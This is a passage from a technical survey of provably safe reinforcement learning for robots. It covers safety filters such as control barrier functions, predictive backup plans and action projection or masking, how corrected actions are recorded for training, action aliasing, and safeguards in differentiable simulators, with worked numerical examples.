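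The check also yields the whole set of safe actions. Walter and colleagues enclose the robot's behaviour around the current state in a linear model plus a zonotope of possible errors. In this model, the action shifts the centre of the reachable set but does not change its size, so each face of the invariant set gives one linear inequality for the action. Together, the inequalities describe all the actions that pass the check. A strongly nonlinear robot needs a large error set, which leaves fewer safe actions.

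Finding the invariant set is harder and is normally done before the robot moves. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a classical method, covers the state space with a grid and propagates the unsafe region backwards, much as Alshiekh and colleagues do in their game. It can handle sets of almost any shape and approximates the largest possible safe set. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues consider the method infeasible beyond about four variables. At 100 grid points per variable, four variables need 10⁸ points, and the seven-joint arm's fourteen would need 10²⁸.

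Methods based on zonotopes and similar sets avoid the grid, and for most set types their computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables. However, these sets cannot take arbitrary shapes, which makes it difficult to represent a region that wraps around an obstacle. A zonotope can also have a very large number of faces, and Krasowski and colleagues found that listing them took too much computation for systems with many state variables.

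A safeguard can skip the faces and check directly whether one zonotope lies inside another. Deciding this exactly is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Walter and colleagues use a condition that takes less computation and can be checked with a linear program. The condition is sufficient for containment but not necessary, so it sometimes rejects a zonotope that does fit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) likewise writes zonotope containment into the optimisation problem that corrects the action.

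### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* describes the safe set with a single number. The function h(s) is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, so it acts as a safety margin. Forbidding the margin ever to shrink would keep the robot safe, but it would also stop the robot from approaching anything. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual, less restrictive condition:

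dh/dt ≥ −κ(h)

Here κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. The margin may shrink quickly far from the boundary, but the maximum allowed rate falls as the margin does, and is zero when the margin is zero.

For a controller that acts in steps, Schoellig and colleagues replace the rate of change with the difference between one step and the next. With κ(h) = λh and λ between 0 and 1, the condition reads

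h(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) h(current state)

For the braking robot without disturbance, a suitable margin is the gap minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/(2b) = 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 metres. With λ = 1, the robot may use up the whole margin in one step, and the acceleration limit is again 0.87 m/s². With λ = 0.5, it may use up at most half, so it must brake at 0.46 m/s² or more. A smaller λ makes the robot slow down earlier and more gently, but also forbids some safe actions.

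The function has to account for the robot's dynamics, so the gap d alone is not enough. A robot moving at 1 m/s, 0.15 metres from the person, would be 0.05 metres away after the next step. The gap d would still be positive and the condition with λ = 1 would hold, but the robot needs 0.25 metres to stop. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) notes more generally that a geometric constraint alone does not ensure that some input can prevent a later violation.

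With a correct barrier function, the safeguard can find the closest permitted action quickly. The method usually assumes a *control-affine* system, in which the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as motor torques do in the standard equations for a robot arm. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in the action, and finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves in real time. If there is a bounded disturbance, the engineer requires the inequality to hold for the worst case.

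The main difficulty is finding a barrier function. Krasowski and colleagues report that the effort can grow exponentially with the size of the system, and Guerrier and colleagues add that engineers usually do not know in advance how large a safe set they could obtain. Another weakness, noted by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, is that a barrier function may require more braking than the motors can deliver.

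A drone experiment by Yun and colleagues shows that a poorly suited function can worsen performance without reducing safety. A simulated drone had to fly a vertical loop whose top lay above a 3-metre ceiling. Thrust affects the drone's height more directly than rotation does, and the baseline's barrier condition could restrict only thrust. The baseline never exceeded the ceiling, but its root-mean-square deviation from the loop was 3.71 metres. Yun and colleagues' method was equally safe, with a deviation of 0.59 metres.

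### Predictive safeguards and backup plans

A predictive safeguard never computes the full safe set. It shows that an action is safe by finding a plan that starts with the action and ends somewhere known to be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, state this as an optimisation problem that the safeguard solves at every step. Given the policy's proposal a, it looks for a sequence of N actions u₀ to u_{N−1} that

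minimises ‖u₀ − a‖

subject to three conditions: the states follow from the model, every state and action respects its limits, and the last state lies in a *terminal set*. The terminal set is a small region in which a simple controller is known to keep the robot safe for ever, such as hovering near one spot or standing still. For the braking robot, the terminal set is a standstill and the plan is full braking, which leads to the same limit of 0.87 m/s².

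If a valid plan begins with the proposed action, the safeguard lets the action through unchanged. Otherwise it executes the closest action that begins a valid plan. If the search finds no full-length plan, the safeguard can follow the remaining N − 1 actions of the previous step's plan, which is still valid because the robot has carried out only its first action. If later searches also fail, it can keep following that plan until the robot reaches the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over. This fallback makes the induction work without an explicit invariant set.

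A real robot will drift from the planned path, so Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits along the plan. Step i of the plan may use only a share 1 − εᵢ of the permitted range, where

εᵢ = ε(1 − √ρⁱ)/(1 − √ρ)

ε reflects the size of the model error, and ρ, which is between 0 and 1, reflects how well feedback can pull the robot back towards the plan. In the paper's example, ε is 0.02, ρ is 0.99 and plans are 20 steps long, so the limits shrink by about 38 per cent by the end of a plan.

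The example is a simulated pendulum that must swing up from hanging to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185. It succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of experience, and never broke the limits, whereas the same learning method broke them without the safeguard. The safeguard also intervened less often as the model improved. Wabersich and Zeilinger claim safety only with a chosen probability because they learned the model from data. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the approach could give a hard guarantee if the model error had a fixed bound.

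In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make the safeguard fail. They add a second optimisation problem that steers the robot back to states where the original problem can be solved. This second problem always has a solution because it allows the limits to be exceeded at a penalty. The drone safeguard in the previous section had a similar fallback.

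Predictive safeguards need less preparation than the other methods but more computation during operation. Schoellig and colleagues note that the optimization problem is a quadratic program when the model and constraints are linear, but a nonlinear model makes it non-convex and therefore harder to solve quickly and reliably. Moving obstacles are also difficult to handle, because a spot that is safe to hover in now may not be safe once someone walks through it. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to account for such changes while keeping the induction valid.

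Fixing the backup manoeuvre in advance can save computation. The safeguard then simulates the manoeuvre from the state that the proposed action would lead to and checks that it reaches the terminal set safely. Yun and colleagues train the backup manoeuvre by reinforcement learning. Only the small terminal set needs a proof, because the safeguard simulates the learned manoeuvre before relying on it. A bad manoeuvre therefore causes the safeguard to reject more actions than necessary, but it doesn't make the robot unsafe.

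On the drone with ten state variables, the learned manoeuvre recovered from 84 per cent of task-relevant states, compared with 60 per cent for a hand-designed one. The larger safe region reduced the tracking error from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. Each decision took 0.62 milliseconds, and the computation per step grows at most with the cube of the number of state variables, rather than exponentially. However, the proof assumes that the model predicts the drone's motion exactly, which is impossible for a real drone.

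Yun and colleagues also tried adding their safeguard only after training. The drone stayed safe in every run, but it tracked the loop 41 to 45 per cent worse than when it had trained through the safeguard. This is consistent with the results above for safeguards added late.

Backup-based methods all tend to judge safety by whether the backup manoeuvre would work rather than by whether the policy could safely carry on, a bias that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* identifies. For example, a robot whose only backup is braking may have to slow down in front of an obstacle that its policy would have easily steered around.

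### Three ways to correct an action

Once the safeguard has found an action unsafe, it has to substitute a safe one. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish replacement, projection and masking. All three keep the robot inside the verified states, but they expose the learner to different actions.

*Replacement* keeps a safe proposal and otherwise substitutes an action that need not resemble it:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, otherwise ψ(s)

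The replacement ψ(s) can be a random draw from the safe action set or the output of a failsafe controller, such as full braking. A failsafe controller may be the only option when computing the whole safe action set would take too long. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) uses one for a robot arm working beside a person. Its safeguard checks the arm's current motion at high frequency and stops the arm before a collision could occur.

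*Projection* executes the safe action closest to the proposal:

executed action = the â in A_φ(s) that minimises dist(a, â)

Projection usually uses Euclidean distance. Barrier functions and predictive safeguards normally correct actions by projection, since both already solve an optimisation problem. Projection needs a meaningful distance between actions, which may not exist when the actions are discrete, such as "open the gripper" and "turn left".

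*Masking* prevents the policy from proposing an unsafe action at all. With discrete actions, the safeguard sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest:

π_m(a|s) = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / Σ φ(s, a′) π(a′|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy originally gave to action a, and the sum runs over all actions a′. If a policy would accelerate with probability 0.6, coast with 0.3 and brake with 0.1, and accelerating is unsafe, it now coasts with probability 0.75 and brakes with 0.25. With continuous actions, masking can squeeze the full range of actions into the safe range. An action halfway along the full range then becomes the action halfway along the safe range.

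The braking robot shows how differently these corrections affect exploration. Suppose it can choose accelerations from −2 to 2 m/s², accelerations up to 0.87 are safe, and its half-trained policy proposes values spread evenly between 0 and 2. About 56 per cent of its proposals are unsafe.

| Correction | What the robot executes |
|---|---|
| Replacement, failsafe | Full braking in 56% of steps, otherwise values between 0 and 0.87 |
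| Replacement, random | Values from the whole safe range in 56% of steps, otherwise values between 0 and 0.87 |
| Projection | Exactly 0.87 in 56% of steps, otherwise values between 0 and 0.87 |
| Masking, squeezed to −0.87…0.87 | Values spread evenly between 0 and 0.87 |

Projection concentrates more than half of the experience on a single action at the edge of the safe set. After one step at that limit, the robot has exactly its stopping distance left, so full braking is the only action that still passes the test. Krasowski and colleagues cite an earlier argument that, in uncertain real environments, replacing the action with one that moves the robot away from danger performs better than projection for this kind of safeguard.

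Random replacement makes the robot try actions its policy would never have proposed. In the example, the robot brakes in about 39 per cent of steps, although the policy never proposes braking. Random replacement encourages exploration but makes it harder for the robot to exploit what it has learned. With either replacement or projection, the executed actions no longer follow the policy's distribution, which can be a problem for on-policy algorithms such as PPO.

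Masking avoids that mismatch but also changes safe proposals. For example, it changes a safe acceleration of 0.8 to 0.35. The version by Krasowski and colleagues also requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range. In the example, this excludes hard braking. With the disturbance, only values from −2 to −0.98 are safe, so no such box exists. Later variants, including the ray mask, work with more flexible shapes. Experiments are needed to find which correction produces the best policy, because the answer also depends on what the learner records and whether it is penalised for each correction.

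### What the proof does not cover

A safeguard's proof holds only for a given model, specification and set of bounds, so the robot can still cause harm if any of them leaves something out.

Perception is one source of such errors. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the safeguard observes the full state with bounded precision. If the braking robot's sensor measures a gap of 0.4 metres when the real gap is 0.35, the safeguard will approve an acceleration of 0.87 m/s², and the robot will hit the person at about 0.45 m/s even if it brakes fully from the next step on. An engineer who knows that the sensor can be wrong by up to 5 centimetres can subtract that amount from the measured gap, but this doesn't help if a camera misses the person altogether. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) includes bounded sensor and actuator errors in its proofs and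 treats limited sensor coverage separately.

The specification can also omit a hazard. In the main drone experiment by Yun and colleagues, the only safety requirement was to stay below 3 metres, so the reported 100 per cent safety means that the drone never exceeded that height. Flying into the floor would not have counted as a violation. When they added two side walls, they had to redesign the terminal set and its controller and retrain the policies. Similarly, a safeguard that keeps an arm from striking people won't stop it from setting a hot pan down within reach of a child unless the specification rules that out.

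No robot can rule out every collision, because a person or vehicle can hit it even when it is standing still. Krasowski and colleagues say that in practice, engineers often weaken the specification to *passive safety* or *legal safety*, which do not count unavoidable collisions caused by others as violations. Passive safety only requires the robot to be at rest by the time of any collision.

Even this weaker guarantee, passive safety, assumes an upper bound on how fast other people move. The separation of 1.31 metres worked out above assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, but a person running at 3 m/s covers 1.8 metres before the robot has stopped. Stopping may not be enough either, if the robot stops where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* therefore also proves *passive friendly safety*, which requires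 the robot to leave others enough room to stop as well. This proof assumes a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for them, so it does not cover a driver who reacts more slowly.

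## What the policy learns from a corrected action

A safeguard protects the robot even if the policy learns nothing from being corrected, but for the policy to improve, each correction has to enter the training data in some form. Suppose the braking robot's policy proposes an acceleration of 1.5 m/s² and the safeguard lowers it to the limit of 0.87. The next state and the reward result from 0.87, but the policy chose 1.5, and the learner stores only one action for each step.

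### Four ways to record a correction

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. In each, the next state and the reward are the real results of the executed action.

| Option | Action in the record | Reward in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 1.5 | As earned |
| Proposed action with penalty | 1.5 | As earned, minus a deduction |
| Executed action | 0.87 | As earned |
| Both | 1.5 in one record, 0.87 in another | With the deduction for 1.5, as earned for 0.87 |

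On-policy algorithms such as PPO suit the first two options. With continuous actions, PPO usually draws its proposals from a bell curve around a mean μ. After each step it shifts the mean roughly in proportion to

A × (a − μ)

where a is the recorded action and A, the *advantage*, measures how much better the step turned out than the critic expected. Suppose μ is 1.2 and the corrected step turns out worse than expected, with A = −1. If the record contains the proposal of 1.5, the shift is −0.3, and the mean moves towards the safe range. If it contains the executed 0.87, the shift is +0.33, and the mean moves further into the unsafe range. Such errors would average out if the recorded actions followed the policy's own distribution, but the safeguard makes 0.87 far more common than the policy would.

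Off-policy algorithms such as SAC can train on executed actions without this problem. But they then learn nothing about the proposed action of 1.5, which is a reason to record both actions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on executed actions, because a critic trained on proposed actions would credit outcomes to actions the robot never performed. This objection is much weaker if the safeguard is treated as part of the environment. A proposed action of 1.5 then has a definite result, just as a command for more torque than a motor can deliver does. Oh and colleagues prove that the usual convergence guarantees of reinforcement learning still hold in such a filtered environment.

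### The first systematic comparison

Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare replacement, projection and masking. Their two tasks were to balance a pendulum upright and to keep a simulated quadrotor, which moved only in a vertical plane, hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each. Two were versions of PPO, one with continuous and one with discrete actions. The others were the off-policy algorithms SAC, TD3 and DQN. TD3's policy always outputs the same action in a given state, and DQN chooses from a list of discrete actions. All safeguards used the same invariant set, so they differed only in how they corrected actions.

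In the quadrotor tests after training, no policy with a safeguard violated the limits. Without a safeguard, continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent, but discrete PPO learned to hover without any violations. Its reward of −0.11 matched the best that discrete PPO achieved with a safeguard.

On average across the five algorithms, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest reward on the quadrotor and needed the fewest interventions. The next table gives the results for this method. Brackets show the share of steps in which the safeguard intervened, and rewards closer to zero are better.

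| Option | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Executed action | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Both | −0.36 (41%) | −0.38 (32%) | −0.21 (6%) | −0.16 (5%) |

The effect of learning from executed rather than proposed actions depended on the type of algorithm, as the theory predicts. When PPO learned from executed actions, the safeguard still had to override more than 80 per cent of its proposals after training. For SAC and TD3, the choice made little difference. PPO with executed actions also failed on the much easier pendulum. With projection and continuous actions, it scored −1.14 there, compared with −0.06 for PPO with proposed actions.

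Adding a penalty gave the highest average reward and the fewest interventions with either replacement or projection. Recording executed actions helped on average with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more, so the policy is less likely to have proposed the recorded action itself. They recommend using the penalty where possible and recording executed actions only for off-policy algorithms.

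Training with a safeguard can therefore succeed or fail depending on which action is recorded. An engineer who trained PPO through a safeguard but recorded the executed actions might wrongly conclude that the safeguard had prevented learning. The advice on penalties has a narrower basis, because both tasks reward the robot for staying near a point in the middle of the safe region, where a policy that avoids corrections also performs the task well. The advice may not apply to a robot that has to work close to a limit.

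### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* compares two designs for training with a safeguard that projects actions. The first treats the safeguard as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action a, and if the safeguard changes it, the change is not passed to the learning algorithm. The critic estimates the value of a, and the algorithm needs no modification.

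In the second design, the safeguard is the last layer of the policy. The critic estimates the value of the executed action u = g(s, a), where g is the safeguard as before. To improve the policy, the algorithm has to work out how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. For a policy without random noise, the two designs use these slopes to adjust the proposal:

environment: ∂Q_env/∂a

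policy: ∂g/∂a × ∂Q/∂u

Q_env is the critic for proposed actions, and Q is the critic for executed actions. The extra factor ∂g/∂a measures how the safeguard's output changes with its input. Training in differentiable simulators also uses this factor to pass gradients through the safeguard.

The best achievable return is the same in both designs. In each, a state leads to a proposed action, the proposal to an executed action, and the executed action to a reward and a new state. The designs differ only in where they draw the line between policy and environment. The safeguard also leaves safe actions unchanged, so the first design can reproduce any safe policy by proposing that policy's actions.

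For some algorithms, even the training is identical in the two designs. A2C, an on-policy relative of PPO, uses a critic that estimates the value of states and takes no action as input. In both designs, A2C computes the advantage from the same rewards and state values and adjusts the probability of the proposed action, so it makes the same updates if it starts from the same networks. The proof does not cover PPO or SAC, which modify the basic policy gradient. Algorithms with deterministic policies, such as TD3, can learn different policies under the two designs.

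### Action aliasing

Both designs lose information when the safeguard maps several unsafe proposals to the same safe action. This is called *action aliasing*. Suppose a drone near a wall chooses an acceleration x towards the wall and an acceleration y along it, and the safeguard limits x to 1 m/s². Let the value of the executed action be

Q(x, y) = −(x − 0.4)² − (y − 0.2)²

The best action is (0.4, 0.2), which is safe. A half-trained policy proposes (2, 0.8), and projection changes this to (1, 0.8), which has a value of −0.72. Projection would also change (1.5, 0.8) and (3, 0.8) to (1, 0.8), so those proposals would lead to the same reward and next state. The same happens along every outward normal, a line that leaves the safe set at right angles to its boundary.

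If the safeguard is part of the environment, an accurate critic assigns −0.72 to all these proposals. The critic's slope in x is zero, so the policy's updates don't reduce x. The slope in y is still −1.2, so the policy lowers y and settles at (2, 0.2). The drone then executes (1, 0.2), which has a value of −0.36, and never reaches the best action, even though that action is safe.

If the safeguard is part of the policy, the critic does provide the missing slope. At the executed action (1, 0.8), the value changes at a rate of −1.2 in both directions. But a small change in the proposed x doesn't change the executed x, so the x entry of ∂g/∂a is zero and cancels the slope in that direction. The policy again adjusts only y. If the safeguard also limited y to 0.5, the proposal would be corrected to the corner (1, 0.5). Small changes to the proposed x or y would then leave the executed action unchanged,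 and the policy would receive no gradient.

Safeguarding the policy is the more sophisticated design, but it is more vulnerable to aliasing because the zero in ∂g/∂a is exact at every update. The critic, by contrast, is flat only if it is accurate, and a neural network trained on limited data tends to smooth the boundary between the safe and unsafe regions, which can leave a useful slope.

Random exploration helps if it sometimes produces a safe proposal, because the learner can then compare the results. Safe proposals become unlikely when the policy's average proposal is far beyond the limit. If its proposals for x vary around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, only about one in 2,300 falls below a limit of 1.

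A safeguard that switches to a fixed fallback causes more aliasing than projection does, because it replaces every unsafe proposal in a given state with the same action. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that the executed action no longer depends on the policy once such a fallback takes over. It instead proposes a gradual transition that shifts the policy towards safe behaviour and reduces its random exploration as the safety margin shrinks.

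### How a correction penalty helps, and how it distorts

The usual remedy for aliasing is a correction penalty based on squared distance, like the one in the drone experiments:

training reward = r − w‖a − g(s, a)‖²

Here w is the weight, written α earlier. In the example of the drone near the wall, with w = 0.5, a proposal of (2, 0.2) is penalized 0.5 points and a proposal of (1.5, 0.2) only 0.125. The value now has a slope of −1 in the x direction at x = 2, so the policy starts to reduce x. The slope fades as x approaches the limit, but exploration and the critic's rounding can move the policy past it. On the safe side, the task's slope then leads the policy to x = 0.4.

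In theory, this penalty need not change which behaviour is best, because a policy without random noise can always propose the corrected action directly, with the same result and no penalty. The distortion arises because policies explore during training. Suppose the drone's task instead rewards acceleration towards the wall, with one point for each m/s² up to the safeguard's limit of 1. The policy's proposals vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the mean is at the limit, half of all proposals incur a penalty, so a heavy penalty pushes the mean lower. The mean that maximises the expected training reward is about 0.77 with w = 10 and about 0.47 with w = 100.

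Large penalties can also hinder learning early in training, as with the drone that learned to hover. The figure-eight flights worked with a wide range of penalty weights, but other tasks do not.

If the safeguard is treated as part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the lost gradient direction, because ∂g/∂a still cancels it. The algorithm therefore has to penalise the proposed action directly. One method adds the squared distance between the proposed and corrected actions to the policy's loss. This pulls unsafe proposals to the safety boundary but no further, and it considers only the current step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proposes a second critic that estimates all future correction penalties from the proposed action. This critic's gradient reaches the policy without passing through the safeguard.

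### What the two designs achieved

The same work tests both designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point mass around three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. TD3 and A2C were each trained seven times for each setting, with penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The table gives the average returns for TD3, using the best of the four weights for each method that has one, which favours the modified versions. Returns closer to zero are better.

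| Task | Environment: no penalty | Environment: penalty | Policy: unmodified | Policy: distance loss | Policy: penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without modifications, safeguarding the environment was clearly better in three of the four tasks. Several runs that safeguarded the policy failed to converge, as one would expect if aliasing affects every update. Either remedy improved the results of safeguarding the policy in all four tasks, and in each task at least one remedy matched or beat the penalised environment in statistical tests. However, training took about 4 to 12 times as long, because the computer has to differentiate through the projection.

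The distance loss worked best in the obstacle task, where an obstacle always stands between start and goal. The best safe action there usually lies on the boundary of the safe set, so pulling proposed actions only as far as the boundary is enough. In the other tasks, the penalty critic did better because it can move the policy into the interior.

The penalty in the environment was less reliable than the earlier benchmark suggests. Every penalty weight lowered TD3's average return on the pendulum and building tasks. In the building task, a weight of 1 reduced interventions from about 17 per run to none, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. The policy had learned to avoid corrections by accepting less comfort or higher electricity costs. The spread between runs was often at least half the average, so small differences in the table mean little.

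Without modifications, the two designs produced identical results for A2C, as the theory requires. On the pendulum, a penalty with a weight of 0.5 raised A2C's return from −177.1 to −24.6, but a weight of 2 raised it only to −156.4. In the obstacle task, every weight made A2C worse. At a weight of 1, the return fell from −19.5 to −50.2 and interventions rose from 57 to 100 per run, although the penalty is meant to reduce them.

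An engineer can therefore start by safeguarding the environment without a penalty, and add one if the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions. The penalty's weight needs testing on the task itself, judged by the return excluding the penalty, because a low number of interventions can mean that the policy has become overly conservative.

### Newer results on aliasing

Aliasing can also stop training. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with a safety filter based on a learned model. They treated the filter as part of the environment, and 4 of 10 runs stalled because the critic had become flat. Penalizing corrections prevented the stalls.

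They also tried a critic trained on executed actions, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends, and training still stalled. Such a critic has no data on the value of unsafe proposals, so its estimate for one is a guess. If the proposal first passes through the safeguard, the policy still gets no learning signal in the lost direction. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron stress that the policy and critic updates must be consistent about whether the value refers to the proposed or the executed action.

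Other recent methods train the policy to propose actions closer to the corrected ones without changing the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds an "anticipation loss" to PPO for this purpose. Its filter uses a linear approximation around the proposed action, so it is also more accurate when corrections are smaller.

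Some policies learn well without any such help. Zhang and colleagues update PPO with the proposed action and the filtered robot's return, and they add no safety term to the task reward. Their point mass still came close to the best possible return. Aliasing does little harm in that task because the best behaviour lies at the limit, so the filter corrects a proposal beyond it to the right action.

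### Fewer emergency stops near people

When a robot works beside a person, frequent interventions affect more than learning. An arm that brakes abruptly can startle people and strain its joints, and it needs time to restart. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, looked for ways to reduce such stops without weakening the safety guarantee.

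The first penalty tested was a fixed deduction for each intervention, in a task where a simulated robot has to reach the right button among moving obstacles. A deduction of 0.01 did not change how often the safeguard intervened. With a deduction of 0.1, the robot put avoiding interventions above everything else and performed much worse. A fixed deduction also gives less guidance than one based on distance, since it is the same for a proposed action just beyond the limit as for one far beyond it.

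Thumm and colleagues' alternative corrects actions earlier. Each action of the policy lasts for several control steps, and the original safeguard checks at every step whether the arm has to stop. The alternative adds a check before the action begins. It predicts the whole action followed by a stop, and compares the space the robot could occupy with the space the person could occupy. If the two overlap, the robot takes a different action from the start. *Proactive replacement* tries random actions until one passes the check. *Proactive projection* looks for a nearby target position that the robot can reach without a conflict. If neither finds a suitable action, the robot executes a neutral one. The original safeguard stays active throughout.

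In the main experiment, a simulated six-joint arm had to reach a target while a simulated person nearby replayed recorded human movements. Each policy trained for a million steps, with five random seeds. With PPO and the original safeguard alone, the arm made an emergency stop in 2.5 per cent of steps, and in up to 7.5 per cent early in training. Both proactive methods reduced this to about 0.25 per cent, or about one stop instead of ten in a full 400-step run. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. An algorithm designed to learn to keep interventions below a set limit never found a good policy, even after extensive tuning.

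Replacement did worse in the simpler navigation tasks, where it often failed to find an action that passed the check. Projection greatly reduced interventions in all of these tasks and lowered return only slightly.

These figures include emergency stops but not the proactive corrections that prevented them. They show that the arm moves more smoothly, but not that its policy proposes fewer unsuitable actions. The extra check may account for most of the improvement, in which case the arm would need it in operation too.

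Thumm and colleagues also ran the policies on a real arm of the same kind. They report that it moved more smoothly and stopped less often with the proactive methods, but they give no measurements. They argue that their safeguard bridges the gap between simulation and reality because it guarantees safety in both, but this argument does not extend to the policy's performance.

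## Safeguards inside differentiable simulators

PPO and SAC treat the simulator as a black box. They try actions, record the rewards and estimate from many records which changes to the policy would raise the return. A *differentiable simulator* also computes how a small change in the action would affect the next state and the reward, so the learner can calculate the direction of improvement. Walter and colleagues present their method as the first provably safe one for this kind of training. The main difficulty is that the safeguard sits between the policy and the simulator, so the calculation must also pass through the safeguard.

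### Gradients from the simulator

Suppose the braking robot travels at 1 m/s, chooses an acceleration for the next 0.1 seconds, and receives the reward −(v′ − 1.05)², where v′ is its speed afterwards. An acceleration of 0.8 m/s² brings it to 1.08 m/s and gives a reward of −0.0009. A sampling algorithm receives only this number, so it needs other attempts for comparison to determine whether a higher or lower acceleration would be better. A differentiable simulator also supplies the slopes. The reward changes by −0.06 per unit of speed, and the speed changes by 0.1 per unit of acceleration, so the reward changes by −0.006 per unit of acceleration. Because this slope is negative, one attempt is enough to determine that the robot should accelerate less. For an arm with seven motors, one attempt gives seven slopes, whereas a sampling algorithm still receives a single reward.

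Actions also affect later rewards, because they change the states that follow. The learner therefore runs the simulation forward, stores every step and multiplies the slopes together from the last step back to the first. This is called *analytic-gradient* or first-order reinforcement learning.

Analytic gradients can greatly shorten training. *∇Mimic* (Lu and Chen, 2026) used one GPU to train a simulated humanoid to imitate 40 recorded human motions. PPO reached a tracking score of 0.721 after six hours. The analytic-gradient method passed that score in a minute and a half and levelled off at 0.929.

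Multiplying many slopes can also make the gradient useless. If each step magnifies a small deviation by a factor of 1.1, 32 steps magnify it about 21 times and 300 steps more than a trillion times. Short-Horizon Actor-Critic (SHAC), the algorithm that Walter and colleagues use, therefore differentiates through only a short window of N steps and lets a critic V estimate the rest:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹r_{N−1} + γᴺV(s_N)

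Differentiable simulation works well for smooth motion, but ground contact remains a problem because forces change abruptly when a foot lands. Lu and Chen found states with crossed feet in which a single control step amplified the gradient up to 360 million times, and SHAC failed on their humanoid within minutes. They addressed this by limiting the influence of each extreme sample. Walter and colleagues' three tasks involve no contact.

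### The chain rule through the safeguard

Let a be the proposed action, aₛ = g(s, a) the action that the safeguard lets through, and s′ the next state. The gradient of the immediate reward is then

∂r/∂a = (∂r/∂aₛ + ∂r/∂s′ × ∂s′/∂aₛ) × ∂aₛ/∂a

The bracket comes from the simulator and measures how the executed action affects the reward, both directly and through the next state. The last factor comes from the safeguard. If the action has several components, this factor is a matrix called the safeguard's *Jacobian*, whose entries are the rates at which each executed component changes with each proposed one.

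A sampling algorithm can treat the safeguard as part of the environment and ignore the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposed one. An analytic-gradient algorithm needs that derivative to carry the gradient from the reward back to the policy. It therefore can't use safeguards that replace an unsafe action with a random safe one or switch to full braking, because the executed action then no longer varies with the proposed one.

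Walter and colleagues require a safeguard to map every action to a safe one and to have a usable gradient everywhere, including at kinks. Ideally, it would also preserve the gradient in every direction, intervene rarely and compute quickly. They adapt two existing safeguards, boundary projection and the ray mask, neither of which has all these properties. Both work with safe action sets built from zonotopes.

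Finding the safe action means solving an optimisation problem whose solution usually has no explicit formula. Walter and colleagues therefore differentiate the equations that hold at the optimum, which gives the gradients without storing the solver's intermediate steps.

### Boundary projection

*Boundary projection*, described above, moves an unsafe action to the nearest point on the boundary of the safe action set. The resulting action aliasing removes the gradient component perpendicular to the boundary.

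Walter and colleagues prove this for zonotopes in terms of the Jacobian's *rank*, the number of independent directions in which the executed action responds to the proposal. For an action with d components, the rank is d if the proposal is safe and at most d − 1 if it is not. Their proof shows that the Jacobian keeps only movements along the face of the safe set on which the corrected action lies, and removes movement in the direction of the correction, which is perpendicular to that face.

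When the action has only one component, the safeguard blocks the entire gradient if the proposed action is outside the safe set. Suppose the braking robot proposes 1.5 m/s² and the safeguard lowers it to the limit of 0.87. The robot reaches 1.087 m/s, faster than the ideal 1.05, and the simulator returns a slope of −0.0074, which correctly indicates that less acceleration is better. But the safeguard's slope is zero, so the product of the two slopes is zero and the policy keeps proposing 1.5. If this happens in every state the robot visits, training stops permanently.

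### The ray mask

The *ray mask* avoids this by moving every action, safe or unsafe, towards a centre c of the safe action set. It draws a ray from c through the proposal and compresses the part of the ray that lies within the full action range until it fits into the safe part:

g(a) = c + ω λ_safe d

Here d is the direction of the ray, a vector of length 1, and λ_safe is the distance from c to the edge of the safe set along it. The factor ω, between 0 and 1, determines how far along that distance the executed action lies. The basic version is linear:

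ω = λ_a / λ_all

where λ_a is the distance from c to the proposal and λ_all the distance from c to the edge of the full action range.

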